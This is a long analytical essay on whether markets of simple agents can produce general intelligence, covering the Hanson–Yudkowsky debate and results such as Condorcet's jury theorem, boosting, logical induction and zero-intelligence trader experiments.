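The partial derivative ∂*Y*/∂*xᵢ* measures how much *Y* rises when one input increases slightly and the others stay the same. In a pencil factory, the inputs would include cedar, graphite, machines and hours of work. Hanson saw that the hard part would be deciding which inputs or features count as the system's "intelligence". The engineer's training surely counts, and perhaps the filing system does too.

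Yudkowsky replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), which begins with a catalogue of 71 definitions of intelligence compiled by the AI researcher Shane Legg. He dismissed the 18 from dictionaries and the 35 from psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts". He wanted a definition that would apply to things other than people and that an observer could use without assuming the system's goals in advance.

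Yudkowsky conceded that dividing optimisation by resources was crude. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both score 40 bits per trillion operations, but they may be very unequal. If a guess took one operation, blind guessing would find a 40-bit solution after about 1.1 trillion operations on average, so the first mind might be no better than chance. An 80-bit solution would take about 1.2 trillion trillion guesses, but the second mind found one with two trillion operations. He still doubted that dividing a small change in output by a small change in resources was much less naive.

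His main objection was to the use of prices. Economists can add up very different inputs and outputs because a market has priced each one, but somebody has to do the valuing, and a society with stupid hedge funds will get stupid valuations. In an earlier comment, he had noted that an economist can let traders work out what things are worth, whereas an AI designer is in the trader's position because the AI has to do the valuing itself. Branwen later made a very similar remark about weighing and thinking. The objection also means that we can't use the prices a human economy sets to measure how smart it is, because a foolish economy would look efficient at its own foolish prices.

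Yudkowsky considered one way for a mind to have prices without traders. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that a rational AI should balance its resources so that it gains nothing by moving a little computing power from one task to another. If *U* is the result it expects and *rᵢ* is the computing power it gives to task *i*, then at the best balance

∂*U*/∂*r*₁ = ∂*U*/∂*r*₂ = …

The common value works like a currency inside the AI, as in Hayek's picture of a single mind that attaches a number to each scarce resource. Yudkowsky agreed that this helps a designer who can assume the AI is well balanced, but it doesn't help an observer determine whether the AI is balanced. If a mind treats one unit of memory as worth two units of processing, memory may really be that valuable, or the mind may be wasting half its processing.

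He also argued that information isn't interchangeable in the way that steel is. A second tonne of steel is worth about as much as the first, but a second copy of a file adds little value. When someone draws on a thousand memories to write an original essay, it is hard to measure the output or how much of any resource it took. This is a real difficulty, but it may be the least damaging of his points, because economists routinely value unique things, such as houses and paintings, by what people would pay for them. That method again has the problem of relying on people's judgement.

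Another of Yudkowsky's objections matters more to the claim that intelligence can be built from simple components. All the data on the market value of intelligence come from differences between humans. He asked, "how much would you pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund?" A few extra IQ points may raise a person's earnings only slightly, but it would be absurd to extrapolate from this that a chimpanzee would make a slightly below-average fund manager.

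This objection is compatible with Hanson's framework, although neither man combined them. If output is *f*(*a*, *o*), where *a* is the ability of the parts and *o* is the quality of their organisation, then the factor-isolation objection is that we can learn from real economies how output changes with organisation (∂*f*/∂*o*) only where *a* is near the human level.

Yudkowsky's own measure had problems too. A reader called Toby compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million binary digits. In the first, no two neighbouring digits may differ. Only two of the 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must encode a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores fewer bits, even though writing a song is much harder than the first task, which takes a few lines of code. Yudkowsky replied that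 the first task looks easy because Toby had already invented the short program in his head without noticing the effort, and that someone who could only submit strings and hear "good" or "bad" would find it harder than the song. Another reader pointed out that the first task becomes easy again if the tester says how close each string is, which is also how Simon's clicking safe differs from his silent one.

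### Where the car designs come from

The next day, in *Intelligence in Economics*, Yudkowsky considered the reverse question of what a concept of intelligence could do for economists. A factory needs a design to turn steel and rubber into cars. The design comes from human beings, whose shared genes build brains with a shared architecture. Economists can leave this architecture out of their models because every economy they study has it.

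This is probably the closest anyone in these discussions came to the factor-isolation objection. Yudkowsky identified the intelligent parts, explained why economists overlook them, and said they are essential. But he was arguing about what economics leaves out, and didn't say that economies therefore fail as evidence for what simple parts could do together.

One commenter asked what difference this makes to economics. If an idea about intelligence applies to economies, it should explain something that ordinary economics can't, or at least simplify a known result. Economists already get good results by assuming an imaginary, perfectly calculating person. The commenter added that a theory meant for building AI loses nothing if it has no use in economics. This is a convincing defence of economics, since economists can leave out a factor that never changes, just as bridge builders on Earth can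 treat gravity as a constant. But an engineer who wants to build a market out of small programs can't assume that factor stays the same, much as someone building a bridge on the Moon can't assume Earth's gravity.

When LessWrong reran the series in 2012, a reader replied that intelligence varies enough to matter in economics. Cadillac tried for years to take customers from Mercedes and mostly failed, though it could buy the same steel. The reader also estimated how much extra information a great investor uses. If doubling one's money relative to the market takes one bit, then beating the market by 25% a year takes log₂ 1.25, or about a third of a bit, each year. Over fifty years that comes to 16 bits, or two characters of ordinary text. This figure measures only an advantage over other clever investors and leaves out the intelligence they all need to take part.

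Another commenter in 2008 defended Baum. For this commenter, the central question was how billions of neurons cooperate so well when each can compute very little and receives very little information. The commenter saw a clear parallel with an economy in which no single person knows how to make a pencil. Baum and the physicist David Wolpert had proposed a framework of rules under which self-interested agents produce a good result for the whole. Baum's rules resemble those of capitalism. They protect property and keep the total amount of money constant, so no agent can print its own.

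Baum's own summary, as it appears in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Manifesto for an Evolutionary Economics of Intelligence* (2007), is more careful than the comparison with pencils. He starts with learning in very complex environments, which he thinks requires modules, and warns that even rational agents will collaborate only if someone imposes the right structure on them. He then offers a theorem about what that structure should be. This argument doesn't rely on the success of real economies. Economics suggested the rules, but one can judge them by a proof or by experiments such as those in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999), where small programs learned to solve block-stacking problems.

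Other readers were less enthusiastic about markets. One described the market as an optimiser that gives resources to people who use them well, but thought it a mistake to look for intelligence in it. Another, discussing Hayek, denied that planned economies fail because self-organisation is better in general, and argued that a central plan may sometimes work better, even inside a robot. The same reader argued that all economies are planned, some by a few people with too little data and others by many people with more. If that is right, an engineer who removes the planners from a market hasn't copied a market.

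### Abstractions and what they leave out

Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the question a few weeks later, in the longer debate on how fast AI would progress. The collected volume by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues includes Hanson's post "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and Yudkowsky's "Whence Your Abstractions?". Hanson said that he wasn't relying on surface resemblances. An abstraction ignores some details to bring out others, and economists have abstractions that have proved useful in many settings. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could tell that an abstraction developed for human societies would still hold for a very different kind of mind.

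Both had a point. A calculation of how hard a hammer hits can ignore the hammer's colour and still hold for hammers that nobody has made yet, but we know that colour is irrelevant because we understand how hammers work. An economist who treats workers as interchangeable units of labour leaves out their ability to talk, plan and learn a new trade. No human economy could have shown whether that omission was safe, because human workers all have these abilities. Yudkowsky later made the same complaint in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, arguing that Hanson's model of growth doesn't cover minds more intelligent than any human. In *Four ways econ makes people dumber re future AI* (2025), Steven Byrnes objects that the words "labor" and "capital" attach a set of assumptions to a superficial difference, whether something is made of flesh and blood, and that AGI will break those assumptions.

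Despite their disagreements, the main participants all thought that engineers could eventually build a general intelligence, and none believed that the brain contains anything magical. Hanson, Yudkowsky and Goertzel also agreed that the resources a mind uses are part of the question, and Loosemore and Yudkowsky agreed that describing good reasoning is different from building something that reasons.

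Hanson, Yudkowsky and Loosemore talked past each other mainly because they used "intelligence" to mean different things. When Hanson wrote about the intelligence of the world economy, he meant how many problems it can solve, so a larger population with more knowledge counts as more intelligent even if no individual is cleverer. Yudkowsky wanted to know what lets anything find a new solution at all. Economic growth is good evidence about how many problems an economy can solve but weak evidence about what makes finding solutions possible, so Hanson and Yudkowsky could each reasonably think the other was ignoring the facts. Loosemore was asking whether a designer can predict what a system will do, and his doubts applied as much to Yudkowsky's plans as to any market of programs.

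Baum's defenders claimed that under the right rules, agents pursuing their own interests will produce a good result for the whole. This claim doesn't depend on how anyone defines intelligence. A mathematician can check what such a guarantee assumes about the agents, and how much ability those assumptions implicitly require.

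## What theorems about combining parts prove

Several theorems prove that parts can together do something none of them can do alone. We can see exactly which assumptions a proof uses, which we can't do for the success of an economy. So for each theorem we can ask how capable the parts must be, what the mechanism that combines them must do, and how much the designer must already know.

### One kind of gate

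A NAND gate has two inputs and one output, each of which is 0 or 1. The output is 0 if both inputs are 1, and otherwise it is 1. If we write this operation as ↑, then

NOT *a* = *a* ↑ *a*

*a* AND *b* = (*a* ↑ *b*) ↑ (*a* ↑ *b*)

*a* OR *b* = (*a* ↑ *a*) ↑ (*b* ↑ *b*)

A rule that turns *n* binary inputs into one binary output can be written as a table with 2ⁿ rows. For each row that ends in 1, we can build a small circuit of AND and NOT gates that recognises it, and then join these circuits with OR gates. All three kinds of gate can be built from NAND gates, so for every function *f* from {0,1}ⁿ to {0,1}, some circuit of NAND gates computes *f*. With memory and a clock added, such circuits can form a general-purpose computer.

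Any computable ability can be built from NAND gates, and no part could be more mindless than a NAND gate. This makes it easy to prove that some arrangement of mindless parts has general intelligence, as long as general intelligence is computable.

The theorem does not help with finding the arrangement. Ten inputs allow 2¹⁰²⁴ different functions, or about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸, and the theorem guarantees a circuit for each of them, including the useless ones. The recipe in the proof also starts from the complete table of right answers, so anyone who could follow it would already know every answer the circuit was meant to find. With 300 inputs, the table would have about 10⁹⁰ rows, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

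*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) similarly proves that a market of simulated agents can reproduce the output of any neural network of a common type. Each layer of such a network transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before. In the market, one agent does the work of each layer and passes the result on. But the proof gives money only to the agents whose settings match the layers of the original network, so somebody must have that network first. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope that trading could also train such a market, but the theorem doesn't show that trading would find the right agents.

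### A vote among the fairly reliable

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first theorem about the reliability of majorities in 1785. A group has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. If the voters make their errors independently, and each is right with the same probability *p* above one half, then a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows. For an odd number of voters *N*, the probability is

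*P*(*N*) = Σ C(*N*, *h*) *p*ʰ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ʰ

where C(*N*, *h*) is the number of ways to pick *h* voters out of *N*, and the sum runs over every *h* that makes a majority. If 101 voters are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they are each right 40% of the time, it is right only about 2% of the time. At exactly 50%, the size of the group makes no difference.

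This result supports a narrow version of the sufficiency claim. The mechanism is very simple, and the group is more reliable than any single voter. But voting improves reliability only when each voter can already answer the question better than chance. Somebody also has to supply the two possible answers, so a vote, like Branwen's market, selects among proposals that come from elsewhere.

Shared errors can remove most of the gain from combining judgments. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, consider voters who copy a leader 20% of the time and otherwise judge for themselves. Each person's own judgment, including the leader's, is right 60% of the time. When the leader is right, each follower is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68. When the leader is wrong, this falls to 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, just below one half. The majority of a very large crowd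 will therefore almost always agree with the leader and be right only 60% of the time. The paper gives this figure for groups of every size, but it holds only in the limit. In the same model, 101 voters would be right about 72% of the time and 1,001 voters about 64%, so adding voters in this range makes the group less accurate.

Voters can make the same mistakes without copying each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists causes that a secret ballot can't remove, such as misleading evidence that all the jurors hear, concepts they all share, or a courtroom too hot for clear thinking. If the evidence points the wrong way in a tenth of cases, even an unlimited number of jurors will get about a tenth of cases wrong. Similarly, a thousand copies of a program that always gives the same answer to the same question are no more reliable than one copy.

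A better mechanism can get more from the same voters. Suppose two members of a committee are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time, all independently. A simple majority is right about 88% of the time, which is worse than following one of the two experts. But if the experts have one vote each and the other three share a vote, the committee is right about 93% of the time. Grofman and colleagues report a general rule, which is to give each voter a weight proportional to

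log(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The rule works only if somebody knows or can estimate how reliable each voter is, for example from how often the voter agrees with the majority.

### Training the voters to differ

Condorcet assumed that errors were independent. The computer scientist Robert Schapire showed how to do without that assumption when the voters are rules that a program learns from examples. Suppose the program must learn to separate junk mail from ordinary mail, using messages that people have already labelled. A weak learner finds rules that do slightly better than guessing, and a strong learner finds rules that are as accurate as we like. In *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, Schapire (1990) proved that anyone with a weak learner can build a strong one, using a method now called boosting.

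To state the theorem exactly, let *D* be a distribution, which determines how often each example turns up, and let err(*h*, *D*) be the probability that rule *h* misclassifies an example drawn from *D*. The two kinds of learner must meet these conditions:

- Weak: for every *D*, it finds an *h* with err(*h*, *D*) ≤ ½ − *γ*, where *γ* is a small positive edge.
- Strong: for every *D* and every *ε* > 0, it finds an *h* with err(*h*, *D*) ≤ *ε*.

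Both the weak and the strong learner must succeed with high probability and in a reasonable time, and the edge *γ* can shrink only slowly as the problem gets bigger. According to the theorem, a weak learner exists for a class of problems if and only if a strong one does.

Running the weak learner many times and taking a vote may achieve nothing, because it could return the same rule every time. Schapire's method changes the examples instead:

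1. The learner finds a first rule from the ordinary examples.
2. The method selects new examples so that the first rule is right on only half of them. The first rule is now no better than a coin, so the second must pick up something different.
3. The learner finds a third rule using only examples on which the first two disagree.
4. The three rules take a majority vote.

If each rule has an error of at most *a* on its own examples, the vote has an error of at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³. A vote among three independent voters, each with error *a*, would have exactly this error, so the choice of examples guarantees the accuracy that Condorcet had to assume independence to get. An error of 40% falls to about 35%. The method can then treat each trio as a single rule and combine three trios in the same way. After six rounds it has used up to 729 weak rules, and the error is about 0.24%.

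The words "for every *D*" are essential, because an edge on ordinary examples is not enough. Schapire cites a result by Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant on a family of yes-or-no functions. When all inputs are equally likely, a program can learn to do slightly better than guessing on these functions, but it can't learn to be accurate. In the junk mail case, the learner might begin with a crude rule about the word "winner", but it must then find another that helps with the messages the first gets wrong, and keep finding useful rules each time the method changes the mix. If it reaches a mix on which it can only guess, the guarantee no longer applies.

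Of the theorems here, boosting gives the sufficiency claim the best support. The rules it combines are barely more accurate than a coin flip, the mechanism fits on a page, and the gain is large. For this kind of task, it fills the missing cell in the table of simple and clever parts. But the mechanism needs the right answer to every training example to identify where the first rule went wrong. A later algorithm by Freund and Schapire doesn't need the weak learner's accuracy in advance, but it still has to measure the errors. Boosting therefore resembles a teacher setting exercises more than a market. It also produces a rule for only one classification problem, and a new problem requires new examples and training.

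### Trades that nobody would refuse

According to the first welfare theorem of economics, a competitive market in equilibrium leaves no mutually beneficial trade unmade. A market is in equilibrium if each trader ends up with the best bundle of goods they can afford, given market prices and the goods they started with, and if the traders together want exactly the goods that exist. No other division of the same goods would then make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off.

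The proof takes only a few lines. Imagine another division in which trader *i* gets *yᵢ*. If a trader likes *yᵢ* better than *xᵢ*, it must have been too expensive, since otherwise the trader would have bought it:

**p** · *yᵢ* > **p** · *eᵢ*

If another trader likes *yⱼ* just as much as *xⱼ*, then *yⱼ* must cost at least as much as that trader had to spend, since otherwise the trader could have used the leftover money to buy something even better. In total, the new division therefore costs more than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible because it consists of those same goods.

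The theorem assumes that traders can't influence prices, always want a little more of something, and care only about their own goods, and that everything they care about has a price. For the analogy with minds, the most important assumption is that traders already know what they want and can find the best way to get it. The phrase "otherwise the trader would have bought it" depends on this. With only 20 goods and ten possible amounts of each, there are 10²⁰ bundles to compare. Like Bowman's model, the theorem therefore assumes much of the intelligence that the analogy was supposed to explain.

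It also assumes that the market has reached equilibrium. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh note that computing equilibrium prices for many goods is often intractable. They simply assume a procedure that finds these prices for the market design that needs them.

Even with able traders and equilibrium prices, the theorem guarantees only that the result is efficient given the traders' preferences. A market of block-stacking programs could make every beneficial trade and never build a tower, if none of the programs had a preference for building one. The theorem gives some support to the copying claim when the components are already capable and have the right preferences, but it doesn't support the sufficiency claim.

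### Giving the parts the right goals

A designer who wants a tower has to choose goals for the programs so that they build one when each pursues its own goal. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) study the general problem in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. They start with a world utility, a score for how well the whole system does, and look for private utilities for the parts. The parts are programs that learn from rewards, with hardly any central control. Loosemore raised the same inverse problem with the Game of Life, where the designer starts from the desired behaviour and has to find the rules.

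A small example shows why the choice of private goals matters. Ten messages cross a network with two lines. The slow line always takes ten seconds, while the fast line takes as many seconds as there are messages on it. If each message is routed to minimise its own time, nine or ten of them will take the fast line, and the ten journeys will total 91 or 100 seconds. The best arrangement puts five on each line, for a total of 5 × 5 + 5 × 10 = 75 seconds.

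We can fix this by giving each part credit for the difference it makes. Let *G*(*z*) be the world utility when the parts act as in *z*, and let *z*₋ᵢ be the same situation without part *i*. The private utility is then

*gᵢ* = *G*(*z*) − *G*(*z*₋ᵢ)

Part *i* can't affect the second term, so anything it does to raise its own score raises the world's score by the same amount. In the network, the *n*th message on the fast line adds *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1 seconds to the total, and a message on the slow line always adds ten. The fifth message adds nine seconds and a sixth would add eleven, so exactly five take the fast line. The messages are no more sophisticated than before, but somebody has to work out how the network would have done without each of them. This is the credit assignment problem again, and it is far harder when the parts depend on each other in complicated ways.

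Giving the parts a currency doesn't remove the difficulty. Wolpert and Tumer point out that it will improve some world utilities and damage others. This must be so, because whatever raises one world utility lowers the one defined as its negative. They also observe that an economy has no world utility of its own. We can choose one from outside, such as average economic output, but the traders aren't trying to maximise it. A designer of programs has more freedom than a government, because the designer can choose the whole "psychology" of the parts. This freedom helps only if the designer knows what to choose and the parts are able enough to learn to pursue the goals they receive.

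### A market in mathematical statements

Logical induction is a market that solves this problem for one purpose, assigning sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Ordinary probability theory can't do this, because it requires a consistent reasoner to be as sure of every mathematical truth as of 1 + 1 = 2. Such a reasoner could never be unsure whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Mathematicians are often unsure about such things, and some of their guesses are better than others.

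*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats each statement as a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the statement's probability, so 70 cents means 70%. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices. It exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. For example, if "1 + 1 = 2" cost 50 cents every day, a trader could buy one share a day and gain 50 cents on each new share forever once the proof had appeared.

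Call an assignment of true or false to every statement a world if it is consistent with basic logic and everything on the list so far. A trader exploits the market if the values of its holdings, taken over every day *n* and every world still possible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. The main theorem is that for any such theorem prover, a program can compute prices *P*₁, *P*₂, *P*₃, … that no efficiently computable trader exploits. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day *n* is at most some polynomial in *n*, such as *n*³.

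The theorem is useful because traders could profit from any pattern that an efficient program can detect if the prices did not reflect it. The prices must therefore come to reflect every such pattern, often long before the theorem prover reaches the relevant statements. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" will settle near 10 cents for large *n*. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) list twelve properties one might want in such a reasoner. They designed the market only so that a program can compute the prices and no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten properties follow from these two.

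The construction has four steps:

1. Listing the traders. The algorithm goes through every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit. It runs each program within its limit, and if the program doesn't produce a valid trade in time, it makes no trade that day.
2. Setting budgets. For each whole number *b*, the algorithm makes a version of each trader that cuts back its trades so that it can't lose more than *b* dollars in any world still possible.
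3. Forming a firm. The algorithm combines all these versions into one large trader, giving the *k*th trader with budget *b* a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The weights shrink so fast that the whole firm can never lose more than $2.
4. Finding prices. Each day the algorithm searches for prices at which the firm would gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Over all days, the firm therefore gains less than ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, or $1.

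If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the firm would make unlimited money too, because it holds a fixed fraction of that trader and its other losses are limited. But the firm never gains more than $1, so no trader on the list can exploit the market.

Step 4 works only if suitable prices exist, and some statements seem to rule them out. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader who buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 or above would trade at every price, so no price would be suitable. Traders must therefore change their orders smoothly as prices change, so that at some price between buying and selling they do neither. Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which applies to continuous functions, then guarantees that suitable prices exist for all the statements at once. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains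 that the algorithm checks budgets in every possible world instead of waiting for proofs, which lets it give sensible prices even to statements that nobody can ever prove or disprove.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the list in step 1 includes every efficiently computable trader. Some of these traders are trivial, such as one that always buys "1 + 1 = 2", but between them the others use every efficient method of spotting mathematical patterns that anyone could program. The market is therefore not just a crowd of simple traders who become good at mathematics by trading. The proof depends on the sophisticated traders, because a pattern that no trader can detect need not affect the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that a stricter time limit on the traders would give "dumber" inductors that run faster, so the market's ability depends on the ability of its traders even when the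 market rules stay the same.

Nobody has to invent the clever traders, because a short recipe lists them all, but the recipe is very slow. The *k*th trader isn't allowed to trade before day *k*. There are about 10³⁰¹ programs of 1,000 bits, the length of two or three lines of text, so if the list runs from shorter programs to longer ones, most of them would have to wait about that many days to make their first trade. "Logical Induction" calls its algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also proves that no program can compute, for every provable statement, how long its price will take to get close to $1. Logical induction supports the existence claim for one kind of reasoning, and its rules are short enough to write down, but it is open to Goertzel's objection that intelligence is easy to design if time and memory are unlimited.

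### Where the difficulty goes

Each of the five theorems makes a demand on the parts, the mechanism or the designer:

| Result | Main demand | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Gate universality | The designer must find the arrangement | The existence claim, for anything computable |
| Condorcet's theorem | The parts must beat chance and make independent errors | The sufficiency claim, for reliability on a two-way choice |
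| Boosting | The parts must have an edge on every reweighting, and the mechanism must know the right answers to the examples | The sufficiency claim, for learning to classify |
| First welfare theorem | The parts must know what they want and how to get it, and the mechanism must find equilibrium prices | The copying claim, for capable parts with suitable goals |
| Logical induction | The parts must include every efficient strategy, and the mechanism needs enormous amounts of computing | The existence claim, for judging mathematical statements |

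When a system's parts pursue their own goals, its designer must also make those goals serve the whole, which is Wolpert and Tumer's problem. The two theorems that support a version of the sufficiency claim, Condorcet's and Schapire's, both concern two-answer questions that someone else has already posed. To prove the claim for general intelligence, a theorem would have to show that weak parts and a short mechanism can handle new problems without anyone supplying the answers, the goals or the arrangement. None of these theorems proves this or proves it impossible.

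## Experiments that vary the traders or the rules

In a laboratory market, unlike in a real economy, an economist can replace the people with much simpler traders and keep the same rules. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder did this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) and found that programs naming prices at random could divide up goods about as well as business students.

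### Buying and selling at random

Gode and Sunder used a double auction, in which any buyer can announce a bid and any seller an asking price at any time. Only the highest bid and the lowest asking price count. When the bid equals or exceeds the asking price, the two traders make a deal and the auction continues.

Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a small example. Suppose five buyers each want one unit of a good, and value it at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Five sellers each have one unit, which would cost them 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 to supply. At a price between 5 and 6, the three keenest buyers would trade with the three cheapest sellers. The gain from these trades is the buyers' total value minus the sellers' total cost, or 24 − 9 = 15, and no other set of trades gains more. The price doesn't affect the total, since it only moves money from one trader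 to another. Efficiency is the gain that the traders achieve divided by the largest possible gain:

efficiency = (total value to those who buy − total cost to those who sell) / 15

If all ten people trade, the gain is 30 − 25 = 5, and efficiency is only 33%. The last two buyers have either bought things that were worth less to them than they cost to supply, or caused high-cost sellers to trade.

Sunder (2022) recalls in *The Importance of Structural Rationality* that the experiment grew out of a course on computer trading at Carnegie Mellon University. Six students bought and six sold, each seeing only their own values or costs. Economic theory predicted a price between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties. The students then wrote programs to trade for them and asked Sunder to enter one too. He and Gode wrote a single line of code. A seller asked for a random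 amount between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. These traders had no memory and didn't try to maximize profit, but their market was about 99% efficient, like the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a mistake in the software.

The 1993 paper compared three groups of traders in five markets with different values and costs. The human traders achieved 90.2% to 100% efficiency. Random traders that could not make a loss achieved 97.1% to 99.9%. Random traders without that limit, which might pay $150 for something worth $40 to them, achieved 48.8% to 90%.

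The limit on losses helps partly because it makes random bids informative. A buyer who values the good at 10 bids 5 on average, while one who values it at 4 bids 2, so the buyer who values it more usually outbids the other. But the limit isn't enough by itself. In Tubaro's example, the buyer at 10 could trade with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on down the list. Nobody would lose money, but efficiency would be only 33%. The auction makes this unlikely by giving priority to high bids and low asking prices.

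### Changing the auction

We can partly work out by hand how much each rule contributes. Suppose a seller has one item that costs nothing to supply. One buyer values it at $1, and a very large number of others each value it at *v* dollars, where *v* is less than 1. If the seller picks a buyer at random, the item almost certainly goes to one of the others, so efficiency is about *v*, which could be close to zero.

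Now suppose that every buyer makes one random bid between zero and their value, and the highest bidder must buy. In such a large crowd, somebody will bid very nearly *v*. The buyer with the $1 value therefore loses only by bidding less than *v*, which happens with probability *v*, and the loss to the group is then 1 − *v*. Expected efficiency is

1 − *v*(1 − *v*)

This is lowest, at 75%, when *v* is ½, because a crowd with lower values rarely wins and a crowd with higher values does little harm by winning. Sunder also reports a minimum of 75%, and says that letting sellers name prices as well raises it to 81% if traders can try again when they fail to agree. With only one round of offers, the minimum is 50%. The buyers and sellers are equally mindless in all these cases, so the improvement comes from the rules.

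Experiments with people also show that the rules matter. Gjerstad and Shachat report in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that in 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin let people meet at random and haggle in private. Prices varied widely, and the traders missed part of the possible gain. In 1962 Vernon Smith used a double auction with public bids instead, and prices quickly approached the level theory predicts. Both groups of traders were people, so the difference is good evidence for the effect of organisation on capable components.

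Changing the traders and the rules together is even more informative. After each sale, Gode and Sunder's program cancelled all the remaining offers and let the traders draw new random ones. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is no longer enough for an efficient result. Traders that learn do much better than random ones in this version, although learning slightly reduces efficiency in the original. Whether cleverer traders help therefore depends on the auction's rules, and this kind of interaction makes it unsafe to reason from economies of people to economies of simple programs.

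### Avoiding losses, and getting the price right

Gode and Sunder treated the ban on losses as a form of market discipline, much like a rule that traders must be able to pay. Gjerstad and Shachat reply that the ban is a feature of the traders. An auctioneer may reasonably stop people from bidding more money than they have. But to stop them from bidding more than the good is worth to them, the auctioneer would have to learn how much each person privately values it and confiscate any cash beyond that amount. On this view, Gode and Sunder gave their traders a little rationality and then attributed its effects to the auction.

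Gjerstad and Shachat are right about where the limit belongs, and Tubaro also concludes that these traders have more than zero intelligence. But the traders have only a little more, because checking that a bid is below a known value takes one comparison, about as simple as an ability can be. The original result therefore still supports a claim about very simple components. It also shows that a tiny change in the components can have a large effect, since the same auction performed far worse when the traders couldn't make this comparison.

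The criticism of Gode and Sunder's claims about prices is more serious. They said that prices converge to the theoretical level, because late trades in each trading period tend to happen near it. Prices within a period had a typical standard deviation of 8.53 in Gjerstad and Shachat's simulations with random traders, compared with 1.70 among people. Gjerstad and Shachat compare the random traders' market to a grain exchange where one buyer pays $624 for a contract, the next pays $371 and a later one pays $736, and the same happens the next day. When they used traders that estimate which prices others will accept based on past offers, the standard deviation fell to 1.74, almost the same as for people.

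Cliff and Bruten (1997), in *Zero is Not Enough*, showed that even the average price can differ significantly from the theoretical price when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that simple probability theory predicts by how much. For example, suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 20, and five buyers each value a unit at 100. Competition among the sellers should push the price down to 20. But random traders who avoid losses can never trade below 20, and will often trade well above it. If one buyer and one seller at a time name random prices, and split the difference whenever the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the average price will be 60. All five buyers still get a unit, so efficiency is 100% even though the average price is three times the theoretical price.

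Cliff and Bruten therefore proposed "zero-intelligence-plus" traders, which use a very simple form of learning. Their prices came much closer to those that people reach. The improvement matters because people in an economy use prices to judge scarcity from afar, as well as to divide up the goods in one room. If the price of tin in Hayek's example doubled and halved all day for no reason, distant users couldn't tell when tin had become scarce.

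Sunder reports that the results on efficiency extend to several linked markets, though efficiency falls when traders can hold stocks between them. In another set of experiments, traders who used biased rules of thumb reached the same prices as traders who reasoned correctly about probabilities. So a market can make up for some of its traders' weaknesses, but which ones depends on the market.

Random behaviour can also explain some features of real exchanges. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, tested a model of random orders on data from the London Stock Exchange. The model accounted for 96% of the variation among 11 stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling prices. However, it used rates of order arrival and disappearance measured from the data, and those rates resulted from decisions by real traders and their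 programs about when to trade.

### What the experimenter supplies

Sunder concludes that the rules of markets contain a certain kind of intelligence, the ability to extract the gains from trade. This is a fair summary of the efficiency results. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh go further, citing Gode and Sunder's paper as evidence of "emergent intelligent behaviour" to support building AI systems as markets. The random traders divided up the goods efficiently, but the experimenters had already decided what the goods were, how much each buyer wanted them and how much they cost to make.

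In a real economy, finding those numbers is often the hard part, as it is for the food canner who has to decide what tin is worth, but in the experiment the value appears on the trader's screen. The first welfare theorem assumes that traders can work out what is best for them. Gode and Sunder greatly weakened that assumption, but only for traders who already know what each unit is worth. None of the traders could invent a product, find a cheaper way to make one or notice that the buyers wanted something else. Their success supports the sufficiency claim only for allocating known goods with known values. It leaves open whether a market of simple programs could solve new problems.

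A simulation of the division of labour has a similar limit. Jaffé (2015), in *Agent based simulations visualize Adam Smith's invisible hand*, placed 500 agents on a landscape with separate fields of food and minerals, both of which every agent needed to survive. After 200 steps, agents that could do every job had an average age of about 11 steps, while a population divided into farmers and miners had an average age of about 87. Adding specialised traders reduced this to about 69. When the two fields overlapped completely, agents could gather both goods for themselves, and dividing labour between farmers and miners no longer gave an advantage.

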